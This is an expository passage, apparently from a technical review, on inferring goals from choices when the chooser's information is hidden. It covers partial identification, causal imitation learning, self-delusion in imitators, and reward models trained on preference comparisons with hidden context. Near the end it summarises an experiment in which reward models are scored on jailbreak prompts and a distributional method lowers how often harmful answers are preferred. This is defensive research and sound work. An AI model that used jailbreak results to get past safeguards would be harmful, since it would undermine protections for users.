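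A doctor with no private information would think every patient had a 25% chance of low pressure, and would treat them all alike unless c were exactly 0.25. Assuming no private information therefore gives a precise but unfounded answer, and the matched record contradicts the assumption. A doctor with perfect information would give A to 25% of patients, not 30%, unless the threshold were exactly 0, in which case the doctor would not mind giving A needlessly.

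A second hospital can narrow the range if the doctor has the same threshold in both. In the earlier hospital, where 75% of patients had low pressure and 70% got A, the totals allow any c from 0.17 to 1. Combining the totals from both hospitals narrows the range to between 0.17 and 0.83, and combining the matched choices narrows it to between 0.25 and 0.75. This works even if the doctor had better information in one hospital than in the other, because the learner calculates each range separately before taking the overlap.

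The narrowest range doesn't always reduce the overlap the most. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients have the same probability of survival. Their separate records give ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1, which overlap between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range is the narrowest, but removing it wouldn't change the overlap.

A narrow range doesn't necessarily mean the record is good, either. If a doctor gave A to a random 30% of patients, the share with low pressure would be the same in both groups, so the matched data would fix c at exactly 0.25. If the doctor had perfect knowledge, as in the heart attack example, c could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The method can infer a precise goal from random choices because it assumes that choosers make the best use of their information. If low pressure were more common among patients on B than among those on A, no threshold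 would fit, and the learner could conclude that this assumption, or another in the model, was false.

### The 2017 UK election

With more complicated choices, the learner also needs assumptions about the form of the reward. Gualdani and Sinha prove that if a payoff is the sum of a fixed part for each option and a hidden taste, and neither is restricted further, every set of fixed payoffs is compatible with the observed choices. This holds even if the learner assumes that everyone is fully informed. Gualdani and Sinha therefore use recorded features that vary from person to person, and assume that the hidden taste follows a standard normal distribution.

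The first test of the method used simulated people who gave a recorded feature a weight of 1.3 but didn't always know the hidden part of the payoff.

| What the simulated people knew about the hidden part | Weight if the analyst assumes full information | Identified set |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.3 | 0 to 1.565 |
| Everything for five-sixths of people, nothing for the rest | 1.632 | 0 to 1.706 |
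| Nothing | 15.186 | 0 upwards, with no limit |

Assuming that people have full information works only when they do. In the last row, people's choices depended on the recorded feature alone. An analyst who expected the hidden part to make those choices less consistent would conclude that the feature mattered enormously to them.

Gualdani and Sinha then studied voters in England at the 2017 general election, using a survey carried out just afterwards. Respondents placed themselves and the parties on a scale from 0 to 10 for each of four issues. The model assumes that voters knew the distance between their own position and each party's on these issues, but may have been unsure how much they would like a party's candidates or its positions on less publicised issues. A negative weight on distance for an issue means that voters prefer parties closer to their own position on it.

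| Issue | Weight assuming full information (95% interval) | Range with information unknown |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −0.077 (−0.100 to −0.054) | −0.384 to 0.083 |
| Tax and social care | −0.006 (−0.040 to 0.027) | −0.111 to 0.082 |
| Income inequality | −0.034 (−0.061 to −0.007) | −0.135 to 0.000 |
| Left-right position | −0.151 (−0.178 to −0.123) | −0.395 to 0.008 |

If voters are assumed to have had full information, the data clearly show that they cared about three of the four issues. Without that assumption, every range includes zero, so the data don't establish that they cared about any of them. Gualdani and Sinha point out that in their simulations, people who give the recorded feature no weight and know nothing about the hidden part expect the same payoff from every option, so the way they break ties could produce any pattern of choices. The same is true in the election model,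 which makes ranges that include zero almost inevitable. The more informative result is that the ranges rule out positive weights for inequality and nearly all positive weights for left-right position. These ranges don't allow for sampling error, which would extend the one for left-right position as far as −3.7.

They also estimated how people would have voted with full information. Abstention would have fallen by 3.5 to 15.9 percentage points. Labour would have lost 17 to 23 points and the Conservatives 13 to 17, while the Greens would have gained 15 to 18. The method assumes little about what voters knew, but these narrow ranges depend heavily on the assumption that voters' hidden tastes are, on average, equally favourable to every party. If nothing else mattered, that assumption would give each of the five parties about 19% of the vote and leave 3% abstaining. The estimates put the Greens,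 who had 1.6% in the survey, at between 16% and 19%.

### Exporters and car buyers

An analyst who knows more about the chooser's information can get a narrower range of possible goals. *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes* (Reynaert, Xu and Zhao, 2025) studies choices that depend on a forecast, such as a firm's forecast of its revenue from exporting to a new country. The analyst usually has the actual revenue but not the forecast, and often assumes the two are equal.

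If actual revenue is the forecast plus an unpredictable error, this assumption causes a familiar statistical problem. In a simple linear model, the learned weight is

true weight × Var(forecast) / [Var(forecast) + Var(error)],

so revenue seems to matter less than it does.

Reynaert and colleagues reanalysed the export decisions of 266 Chilean firms between 1996 and 2005, which Dickstein and Morales had studied. For the chemical industry, the table gives estimates of the part of the cost of exporting that doesn't depend on distance, in thousands of US dollars at 2000 prices.

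| What the analyst assumes about firms' forecasts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Firms foresee their revenue exactly | 745 | 176 to 1,315 |
| All firms use the same three facts | 298 | 155 to 442 |
| Firms fall into four types with different information | 96 | 74 to 118 |
| All firms know at least the three facts | A range | 63 to 81 |
| At least one type of firm uses only the three facts | A range | 53 to 110 |

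The three facts are the distance to the country and, from the year before, the firm's domestic revenue and the total revenue of exporters to that country. Assuming that firms have perfect foresight makes exporting look almost eight times as expensive as in the four-type model. Revenue then seems to have little influence on firms' decisions, which the model can fit only with very large costs and random shocks.

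The four-type model is a latent-class method, like those described earlier. It gives a single answer, but the analyst has to list every piece of information that any firm might use. It estimates that 15% of firms used only the three facts, 56% also knew how many firms had exported to the country the year before, and 29% used everything on the list.

The method in the last row requires much less. The analyst needs to know what one type of firm knows, and to find cases where that type makes larger forecasting errors than any other. That type's choices then set a limit on everyone else's. The method can fail if the analyst includes too many unsuitable cases. In a simulation where over a fifth of the cases were unsuitable, the resulting set excluded the true answer. In the Chilean data, though, the two range methods and the four-type model give similar results despite different assumptions, which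 makes the lower cost estimates more believable.

The second application estimates how much European car buyers care about future fuel costs, where 1 means that they treat a euro of future fuel costs like a euro on the car's price. An earlier study assumed that buyers predicted their fuel costs perfectly and estimated 0.91, which suggests that they are only slightly short-sighted. When Reynaert and colleagues allowed for buyers who considered only fuel efficiency or only fuel prices, the estimate fell to 0.23. In two simpler versions of the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.54 and from 0.77 to 0.43.

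These are single estimates from a latent-class model, not ranges, and there are reasons for caution. Reynaert and colleagues say that the data reject perfect foresight, but the estimated share of buyers who have it is zero only in the two simpler versions of the model. It is 10% in the version that gives 0.23. They also say that assuming perfect foresight exaggerates how much buyers care, but in their own simple equation, forecasting errors would make buyers seem to care less, so something else must explain the fall. Still, the results show that whether buyers appear far-sighted or short-sighted can depend on what the analyst assumes they know.

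### Are the ranges too wide to use?

A common complaint about such ranges is that they are too wide to be useful. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran helped propose a cautious method of this kind for surveys with missing answers. By 1977, Manski reports, Cochran had played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful. In the election study, Gualdani and Sinha asked what would have happened if Labour had taken a position on tax and social care two points closer to the low-tax end of the scale. Assuming full information, Labour would have lost 23 points. Without that assumption, the result could be anything from losing its entire vote to gaining 1.6 points.

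Manski replies that when credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they can't draw the strong conclusions they want. A stronger assumption would narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wide range. Manski also argues that a decision-maker doesn't have to pick one possibility.

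For example, suppose a hospital wants software to choose treatments according to the doctor's goals, but knows only that c is between 0.036 and 0.75. If a patient's probability of low pressure is above 0.75, A is better under every remaining goal, and if it is below 0.036, B is better under every remaining goal, so the software can choose for these patients without further assumptions.

For the patients in between, Manski discusses rules such as minimax regret, which picks the action whose worst shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. If the probability of low pressure is p, the loss from giving A exceeds the loss from giving B by c − p. The largest possible regret is 0.75 − p for A and p − 0.036 for B, so under this rule the software should give A when p is above 0.39. Maximin instead compares only the worst possible loss from each action, which puts the cut-off at 0.44.

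Manski accepts that such choices are only reasonable, not optimal. They are also harder to justify when the uncertainty is about someone's goals, because comparing regret across goals requires a common scale. The cut-offs here depend on the convention that the losses from the two errors add up to 1. The hospital could avoid that convention by leaving the patients in between to the doctor.

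## Hidden information in sequences of actions

So far each patient has needed only one decision. Intensive care patients need many, and one hidden fact, such as a blood pressure that stays low all day, can affect every decision. This helps a learner that is watching, because each choice reveals something about the hidden fact. It also makes a new kind of error possible once the learner makes the choices itself.

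### What an earlier choice reveals

Suppose the doctors treat each patient twice, in the morning and in the evening, and a patient's pressure doesn't change in between. As before, 25% of patients have low pressure, and the doctors give Treatment A to 90% of them and to 10% of the others. The record lists only the treatments.

A learner that used only the overall totals would predict A for 30% of patients in the evening. It can predict better by using each patient's morning treatment. Of the patients who got A in the morning, 75% have low blood pressure, so 70% of the morning A group get A again. Of those who got B, only 3.6% have low blood pressure, and 13% get A in the evening. The learner can find the 70% and 13% rates in the record without knowing that blood pressure explains them. Minimum-perturbation IRL relies on the same repetition when it gives each episode its own hidden factor.

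### Mistaking one's own choices for a doctor's

Suppose that software trained on this record replaces the doctors but can't measure blood pressure. In the morning it gives A to a random 30% of patients, and 25% of them have low pressure, the same share as among all patients. In the record, a patient who got A in the morning had a 70% chance of getting it again, because the doctors had seen the patient's pressure. The software's morning choice is random, so its giving a patient A is no evidence that the patient has low pressure.

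If the software follows the record anyway, it will reproduce the doctors' pattern exactly, giving A twice to 21% of patients and B twice to 61%. But only 25% of the patients who get A twice from the software will have low pressure, compared with 96% of those who got A twice from the doctors.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. Let x be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens afterwards. After watching a doctor, the learner should update its estimate of x by

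P(x | a, o) ∝ P(x) P(a | x) P(o | x, a).

After the learner itself acts, it should leave out the middle term, P(a | x), which describes how a doctor who knew x would have chosen. It can still learn from the effects of its action, through P(o | x, a). In causal inference, the learner's own action is called an intervention, written do(a).

For example, suppose 80% of patients improve by evening if they get the treatment that is better for them, and 40% improve if they get the worse one. The table gives the software's estimates for patients it treated with A in the morning.

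| By evening, the patient | Estimated chance of low pressure, own choice counted as evidence | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Has improved | 86% | 40% |
| Has not improved | 50% | 10% |

If the software that counts its own choice then chooses as the doctors would on those estimates, it will give A again to half of the patients who didn't improve, when it should give A to 18% of them. The overall effect over a single day is small, since 63% of all evening treatments suit the patient instead of 64%, but over many rounds the software can get stuck.

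Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed gambling machine in which one arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time. They ran three imitations of 20 pulls each that treated their own past pulls as evidence. Two of these settled on a wrong arm, and one of those two never tried the best arm. Three other imitations, which treated their pulls as interventions, explored more, and each chose the best arm in at least four of its last five pulls.

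More demonstrations won't prevent this, because the 70% in the record is accurate for doctors. The error is small when later observations reveal the hidden fact. It can be large in a language model that treats its own earlier sentences as if someone better informed had written them. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats that guess as evidence that they are.

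Ortega and colleagues propose letting the system act during training while an expert states, at each step, what the expert would have done. The system learns to predict the expert's answer, but its own action enters the history. This can't be done with a fixed record, because once the system chooses B where the recorded doctor chose A, the rest of that patient's record no longer shows what would have happened. Switching to another patient who got B doesn't help, because that patient may have a different blood pressure. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a learner with only a fixed record needs assumptions about the hidden fact. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a separate model to infer what the expert knew.

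### Copying an expert and learning the expert's goal

In behavioural cloning, a system copies choices by learning how likely each action is in each recorded situation and acting accordingly. Unlike IRL, it does not estimate the goal behind the choices.

The difference between copying a demonstrator and using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matters most when the demonstrator is bad at the task. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who accelerates at random and does the right thing half the time, as would a copy of that driver. An IRL learner that already knows the general form of the reward can find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is always right. If the demonstrator is good, though, an engineer may only want a copy that performs equally well. Making one is sometimes possible even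 though the record omits both the reward and some of what the demonstrator knew.

### When copying can work

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when this is possible for a single decision. The learner draws a causal graph, with arrows as in a missingness graph, and erases those that lead out of the action. It then looks for a set of recorded variables, available at the time of the decision, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the performance. If such a set exists, a system that copies how the expert's action depends on those variables will perform as well as the expert.

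An example in Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, concerns a driver who responds to car horns, which a self-driving car with only cameras can't hear. Cars may be in front, behind and to the side, and a horn sounds when an odd number of these three positions are occupied. The driver should act exactly when it sounds. The graph has two routes from the surrounding cars to the driver's performance:

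surrounding cars → horn → driver's action → performance

surrounding cars → performance

With cameras on all sides, the learner can copy the driver perfectly. The positions of the cars determine whether the horn sounds, so knowing them blocks the path from the action back through the horn to the performance. Without a side camera, the learner can't see one of the positions, and the path stays open. The driver is still always right, but no policy available to the learner can be right more than half the time.

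Blood pressure is like the view from the missing side camera because it affects both the doctor's choice of drug and the patient's recovery. If doctors chose for a hidden reason that didn't affect recovery, such as which drug was on the nearer shelf, software could do just as well by prescribing the drugs in the same proportions.

An imitator can perform worse when it uses every recorded variable. Zhang and colleagues simulated a driver who watches the tail light of the car in front, which the drone recording the traffic can't see. The recording shows whether a car on the left brakes. That braking depends on both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the driver's performance. An imitator that ignored the left car's braking matched the driver's performance almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002 between their performance distributions, compared with 0.29 for an imitator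 that used that car's braking.

The test is complete, meaning that if no suitable set exists, copying will fail for at least some mechanisms that fit the graph. It may still work for the actual mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues show that the recorded probabilities sometimes make copying possible even without such a set. The larger limitation is that someone has to supply the graph. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues try to relax this requirement with partial identification in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

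### Several decisions in a row

When there are several decisions, checking each one separately isn't enough. In an example from Kumor and colleagues, two coins are tossed out of the imitator's sight. The expert sees the first coin and calls it. A light then comes on if the two coins differ, and the expert's second call is "heads" if the light is on and "tails" if it is off. The expert wins if the two calls differ when the second coin is heads and match when it is tails. This strategy always wins. An imitator can copy the second step perfectly, because it sees the light, but it has to guess the first call. Since the light reveals nothing about the second coin to someone who doesn't know the first, the imitator wins half the time whatever it does.

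A later decision can also make up for a mistake in an earlier one. Suppose software must guess the morning treatment, a test reveals the patient's pressure by the afternoon, and only the evening treatment affects recovery. The software can match the doctors if it bases the evening treatment on the test and ignores its own morning guess. Kumor and colleagues give a condition that covers both examples, and prove that copying is guaranteed to work if and only if the condition holds. To apply it, one works backwards from the last decision, checking each on the assumption that the imitator, not the expert, will make all the later ones.

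### Extending the conditions to IRL

IRL can fail for the same reason as copying. Ruan and colleagues describe a driver who always responds correctly to a horn that the learner can't hear. Every recorded action therefore succeeds, and each action appears in every recorded situation. The learner has no basis for preferring one action over another, so its policy is right half the time.

Their method uses a graph to choose variables that meet a stricter version of the condition. The learner can then calculate how often any policy would produce each combination of situation and action. It searches for the policy that compares best with the expert under whichever reward function is least favourable to that policy. If the learner knows something about the form of the reward, the learned policy can outperform the expert, as it did in simulations by Ruan and colleagues and in an experiment in *An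 Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. The method guarantees performance, but the reward function it arrives at is a worst case and shouldn't be read as a description of what the expert wanted.

These methods were slow to reach realistic tasks. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested them on simulated robots walking through mazes. The expert could see which way it was facing, while the imitator had only a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. Imitators that used the compass almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. Causal copying, which ignored the compass, achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one, and 31% with a humanoid robot that needed over 1,000 steps. Small errors accumulated until the robot reached places that no demonstration had covered. Tagor and colleagues then combined the causal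 conditions with newer IRL methods that let the robot practise, and used a sliding window of recent steps instead of the whole history. The resulting imitators achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. The researchers designed the tasks themselves, so they knew the causal graph.

### Noise that not even the expert saw

In the work described so far, the demonstrators knew more than the learner. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) adds disturbances that neither the demonstrator nor the learner sees. In its example, experts set airline ticket prices using seasonal patterns and events that the data omit. Operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the profit margin, also affect the final price. The imitator should try to infer the seasonal patterns, because the experts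 responded to them, but should not reproduce the effect of the costs.

Let s be the recorded state at time t, v what only the expert sees, and e the noise that nobody sees. The recorded action is

a_t = π(s_t, v_t) + e_t,

where π is the expert's policy. The imitator can't follow π because it doesn't have v. It does have the history h_t, which contains all states up to now and all earlier actions, so Shao and colleagues set it the target

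g(h_t) = E[π(s_t, v_t) | h_t],

the average of what the expert would do, weighted by how likely the history makes each value of v. If the history implies a 75% chance of a holiday rush, and the expert would charge 200 in a rush and 100 otherwise, the target is 175. This average has the smallest squared error, but it can be an action that no expert would take. If half the drivers would pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into it.

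Plain imitation estimates the average recorded action given the history, which is

E[a_t | h_t] = g(h_t) + E[e_t | h_t].

The last term isn't zero, because the noise affects the states as well as the actions. Suppose a drone pilot means to push right by 2 units for every metre the drone is left of its course. A gust to the right moves the drone 2 metres right and adds 2 to the recorded push, and a gust to the left does the opposite. The learner expects, from the drone's earlier path, that it is now either 10 or 6 metres left of course.

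| Expected metres left | Gust | Actual metres left | Intended push | Recorded push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Right | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | Left | 12 | 24 | 22 |
| 6 | Right | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | Left | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Regressing the recorded push on the actual distance gives a slope of 1.5, but comparing averages gives the correct slope of 2. When the learner expects 10 metres, the average distance is 10 metres and the average push is 20. When it expects 6 metres, the averages are 6 and 12. The gusts cancel out within each group, so the average push changes by 8 for a 4-metre change in average distance, or 2 per metre. The earlier path is an instrument, in the sense introduced in the loan officer example.

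### Using older history as an instrument

This works more generally under two assumptions. The noise must fade, so that e_t is unrelated to anything that happened k or more steps earlier. It must also simply add to the expert's action, with an average of zero. Averaging both sides of the previous equation over everything that could follow the older history h_{t−k} gives

E[a_t | h_{t−k}] = E[g(h_t) | h_{t−k}] + E[e_t | h_{t−k}].

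By the two assumptions the last term is zero, which leaves

E[a_t − g(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

Shao and colleagues solve this with a two-stage algorithm called DML-IL. First they train a model to generate the likely next k steps after an older history. Then they fit the imitator's policy to these generated histories and actions, because the real recent history is correlated with the noise.

The two assumptions are not enough to identify the target policy, although the paper treats them as if they were. The equation has other solutions, including the biased copy, E[a_t | h_t], whose errors also average zero given the older history. In the drone example, a copy that used both the expected and the actual distance could infer each gust and reproduce all four recorded pushes exactly. The learner avoided this only because it assumed the push depended on the actual distance alone. The method therefore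 also needs some restriction on the policies it considers.

Shao and colleagues do measure this danger, with a quantity ν called ill-posedness. It is the largest ratio, among the policies under consideration, of a policy's distance from the expert's to its violation of the equation. If the biased copy is one of those policies, ν is infinite. Their guarantee is that over T steps the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

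T²(cεν + 2δ),

where ε is the error left in solving the equation, c depends on the noise, and δ measures how poorly the history reveals what the expert saw. The proof takes rewards to be at most 1 per step, so the total can't exceed T. Over 500 steps the bound therefore says something useful only if δ is below 0.001.

### Ticket prices and simulated robots

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots, which had to follow a changing target speed that only the expert knew. Each imitator learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. A reward of 1 means performing as well as the expert would without noise, and 0 means performing like a random policy.

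DML-IL came closest to the expert in all four tasks. Plain copying scored close to a random policy in ticket pricing and learned nothing useful in the robot tasks. Adding the history as input didn't help, because the noise still biased what it learned. A method that removed the noise but didn't account for the expert's extra knowledge did better than plain copying but worse than DML-IL.

DML-IL performed worse when the noise lasted longer, because the learner has to use older history as its instrument, and older history predicts the present less well. In the drone example, a much earlier path might lead the learner to expect 8.5 or 7.5 metres instead of 10 or 6. The average pushes would be 17 and 15, which still gives an estimate of 2 per metre. But an error of 1 in the difference between those averages would change the estimate by 1 instead of 0.25. The learner can also infer less from older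 history about what the expert currently sees. When the noise lasted 20 steps in the ticket task, DML-IL did little better than the method that ignored the expert's knowledge.

The learner also has to choose k, and the data generally can't confirm that choice. If k is too large, the instrument is weaker, and if it is too small, the instrument is still contaminated by noise. The table gives average rewards when the noise actually lasted 10 steps.

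| k given to the learner | Half Cheetah robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot tolerated a moderate underestimate and then failed abruptly, while ticket pricing got steadily worse.

When the trained policy runs, its history contains its own actions, so it could fall into self-delusion. That risk was probably small in these tests, because Shao and colleagues included information about the expert's hidden variable in the recorded states. The risk would be greater if only the expert's actions revealed that variable. Shao and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't suit some settings, especially healthcare, where noise often isn't simply added to the action.

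### When the hidden fact becomes more or less common

Sometimes a fact is missing from old records but available to the system that learns from them. For example, a hospital might start measuring blood pressure when it installs the system. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* examines how useful the old demonstrations are in this case, which depends on whether the missing fact is as common in the new setting as in the old one.

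Suppose the doctors always chose by blood pressure and gave A to 25% of patients. The software can consider four fixed rules.

| Rule | Share on A if 25% have low pressure | Share on A if 75% have low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A for low pressure only | 25% | 75% |
| A for everyone else only | 75% | 25% |
| A for all | 100% | 100% |
| B for all | 0% | 0% |

If the software is told that the old patients were like the new ones, of whom 25% have low blood pressure, only the first rule fits, so it can recover the doctors' policy from a record that omits blood pressure. But if half the patients had low pressure and half got A, the first two rules would both fit, and the software couldn't determine which one the doctors followed.

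In general, demonstrations narrow the candidates to the policies that would produce the same overall mix of situations and actions as the expert. The paper proves that demonstrations can't narrow the candidates further, because for any other policy that fits, there is a reward function under which that policy is optimal and the expert's isn't. One cautious response is to pick a fitting policy at random for each episode, which on average is at least better than always using the worst one.

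If the old patients may have differed from the new ones, the demonstrations can become useless. A record with 25% on A fits the first rule if 25% of the old patients had low pressure, and the second if 75% did. One rule gives every patient the better treatment and the other gives every patient the worse one. The paper proves that such a pair of policies always exists when the hidden fact doesn't affect how situations change and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. If the hidden fact instead affects how situations change but not how good they are, a policy that reproduces the recorded mix of situations and actions earns the same reward as the expert did, because the reward depends only on situations and actions.

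*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* includes experiments with a simulated robot that helps a disabled person dress. The demonstrations omitted the person's size, impairment and preferences about touch, and came from a different mix of people than the robot would help. The robot also received an occasional reward for succeeding. When the two mixes differed greatly and nothing corrected for this, the robot didn't learn to dress people well. The correction draws many random reweightings of the demonstrations and uses the one closest to the robot's current behaviour, while the reward keeps the robot working towards the real task. This improved performance in several of the four care tasks. Even uncorrected demonstrations were better than none, so the reward made up for much of the information missing from them.

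A separate test of a simulated recommender system had no such reward. With 100 demonstrations and no shift, the imitator performed as well as possible. Its performance fell as the shift grew. When the new users' characteristics were the mirror image of the old users', it learned a catastrophic policy, even though it had succeeded by its own measure of how closely it matched the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations that pass out of sight

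An older line of IRL research, which Arora and Doshi's survey also covers, deals with demonstrations that the learner sees only partly or through noisy sensors. For example, a robot watching another on patrol might lose sight of it behind a wall. The learner has no record of some of the patroller's positions and movements, but its model already includes them, and the learner often knows how the patroller moves. If the patroller disappears at one end of a corridor and emerges at the other ten seconds later, the learner can work out roughly what it did in between. When several paths are possible, the learner can use expectation-maximisation, with the possible paths in place of latent classes.

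A hidden reason is harder to fill in than the patroller's missing position. The position is missing for only a few seconds, and the learner has a model of what positions are and how they change. The doctors' reason, blood pressure, may be missing from every step of every demonstration, and the learner's model may not include it as a variable. If the learner fills the gaps with such a model, it will reconstruct complete sequences of treatments and still attribute them to the wrong goal. Noisy sensors are also easier to deal with when their errors are unrelated to the demonstrator's choices. The gusts in the drone example distorted the inference more because they changed both where the drone was and how the pilot appeared to respond.

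## Preference comparisons whose reasons were not recorded

A learner that observes a series of treatments has several chances to detect a hidden reason, because the same blood pressure affects one choice after another. In the comparisons used to train language models, it usually has only one chance, and the record contains just the prompt, the two answers and the choice.

Developers usually fit the reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score r, with the Bradley-Terry formula. Under this formula, answer a beats answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each recorded choice pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.1 if the model gave the winner a 90% chance, and 0.9 if it gave the winner a 10% chance.

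Suppose a prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug. Answer 1 is a brief yes, and Answer 2 is a longer warning. A nurse may choose Answer 2 because some of these drugs interact badly with ibuprofen. Another rater may choose it because the instructions said to prefer cautious answers, and another because it looks thorough. Somebody with no preference may click on it at random. All four add the same entry to the record. (The record also omits everyone who decided not to rate, which causes the separate errors described earlier.)

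### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model. Besides hidden reasons, the term covers the rater's identity, the instructions and random lapses of judgement.

They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers, across everyone who might be rating. The proof follows from how training settles down. The upward and downward pushes on answer a cancel out when

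Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over the other answers b, and p(a, b) is the share of people who choose a over b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally common and a score that the model can set freely for each answer.

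Suppose 80% of people prefer answer a by 1 unit of utility, 20% prefer answer b by 10 units, and everyone chooses the one they prefer. Then a wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But b is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. If people follow the noisy-choice rule instead, a wins 58% of the time and the model still scores it higher.

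Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

More comparisons of the same kind won't fix this. If the 20% preferred b by only 1 unit, people who always choose their preferred answer would produce the same data, but a would be better on average, by 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. The reward model gets the order right if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and similarly distributed for every answer, as a rater's tiredness might.

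With more than two answers, the ranking can also differ from what the majority wants. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks b first, although most raters prefer a to b. If the developer had left out c, which everyone considers worse than b, the model would have ranked a first. So the inferred preference between two answers depends partly on which other answers were in the data.

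If the 60% pretended to prefer c to b, the average for b would fall to 40% and a would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which many developers now use to train the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

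### Mixing two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its training data doesn't include which instruction each rater was following.

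They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often a model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
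| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the paper's proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that is helpful but harmful should get a wide range, because raters given one instruction liked it and raters given the other didn't. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak rate to about half that of the standard model, but lowered accuracy by two points.

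The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves, and attributes the rest to hidden context. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method thus detected the conflict without knowing which instruction applied to which comparison. A second version gave 63%, 53% and 41% for the same data, so the figures are better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much context is missing from any one dataset.

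Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) later pointed out, in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, that a separate range for each answer doesn't record which raters liked which answers. If half the raters like each of two answers, the ranges don't show whether the same half liked both. This matters when a system makes a series of choices, because the same people could lose out every time. Their method learns a set of complete reward functions, aiming to include one for each group.

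### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose raters split 50-50 between two answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* examines what a developer can conclude from this, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for choices. A rater's true response to the comparison is +1 if they prefer answer 1, −1 if they prefer answer 2, and 0 if they have no strict preference. Each rater also has a stable type, which covers anything lasting about them, such as their values or how they interpret the task. Let m be the average response for a given type. Three quantities then describe the raters:

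- The aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m across all raters.
- Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between raters.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is the probability that a response is 0.

Most datasets contain forced choices from anonymous raters. If people with no preference choose at random, a rater picks answer 1 with probability (1 + μ)/2. The choices therefore determine μ, but they limit α and τ only loosely, through α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². When the choices split evenly, μ is 0, and either α or τ could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

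The table describes three groups of raters who would all produce an even split.

| Raters | τ | α | Same rater gives a different answer when asked again | Raters who would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
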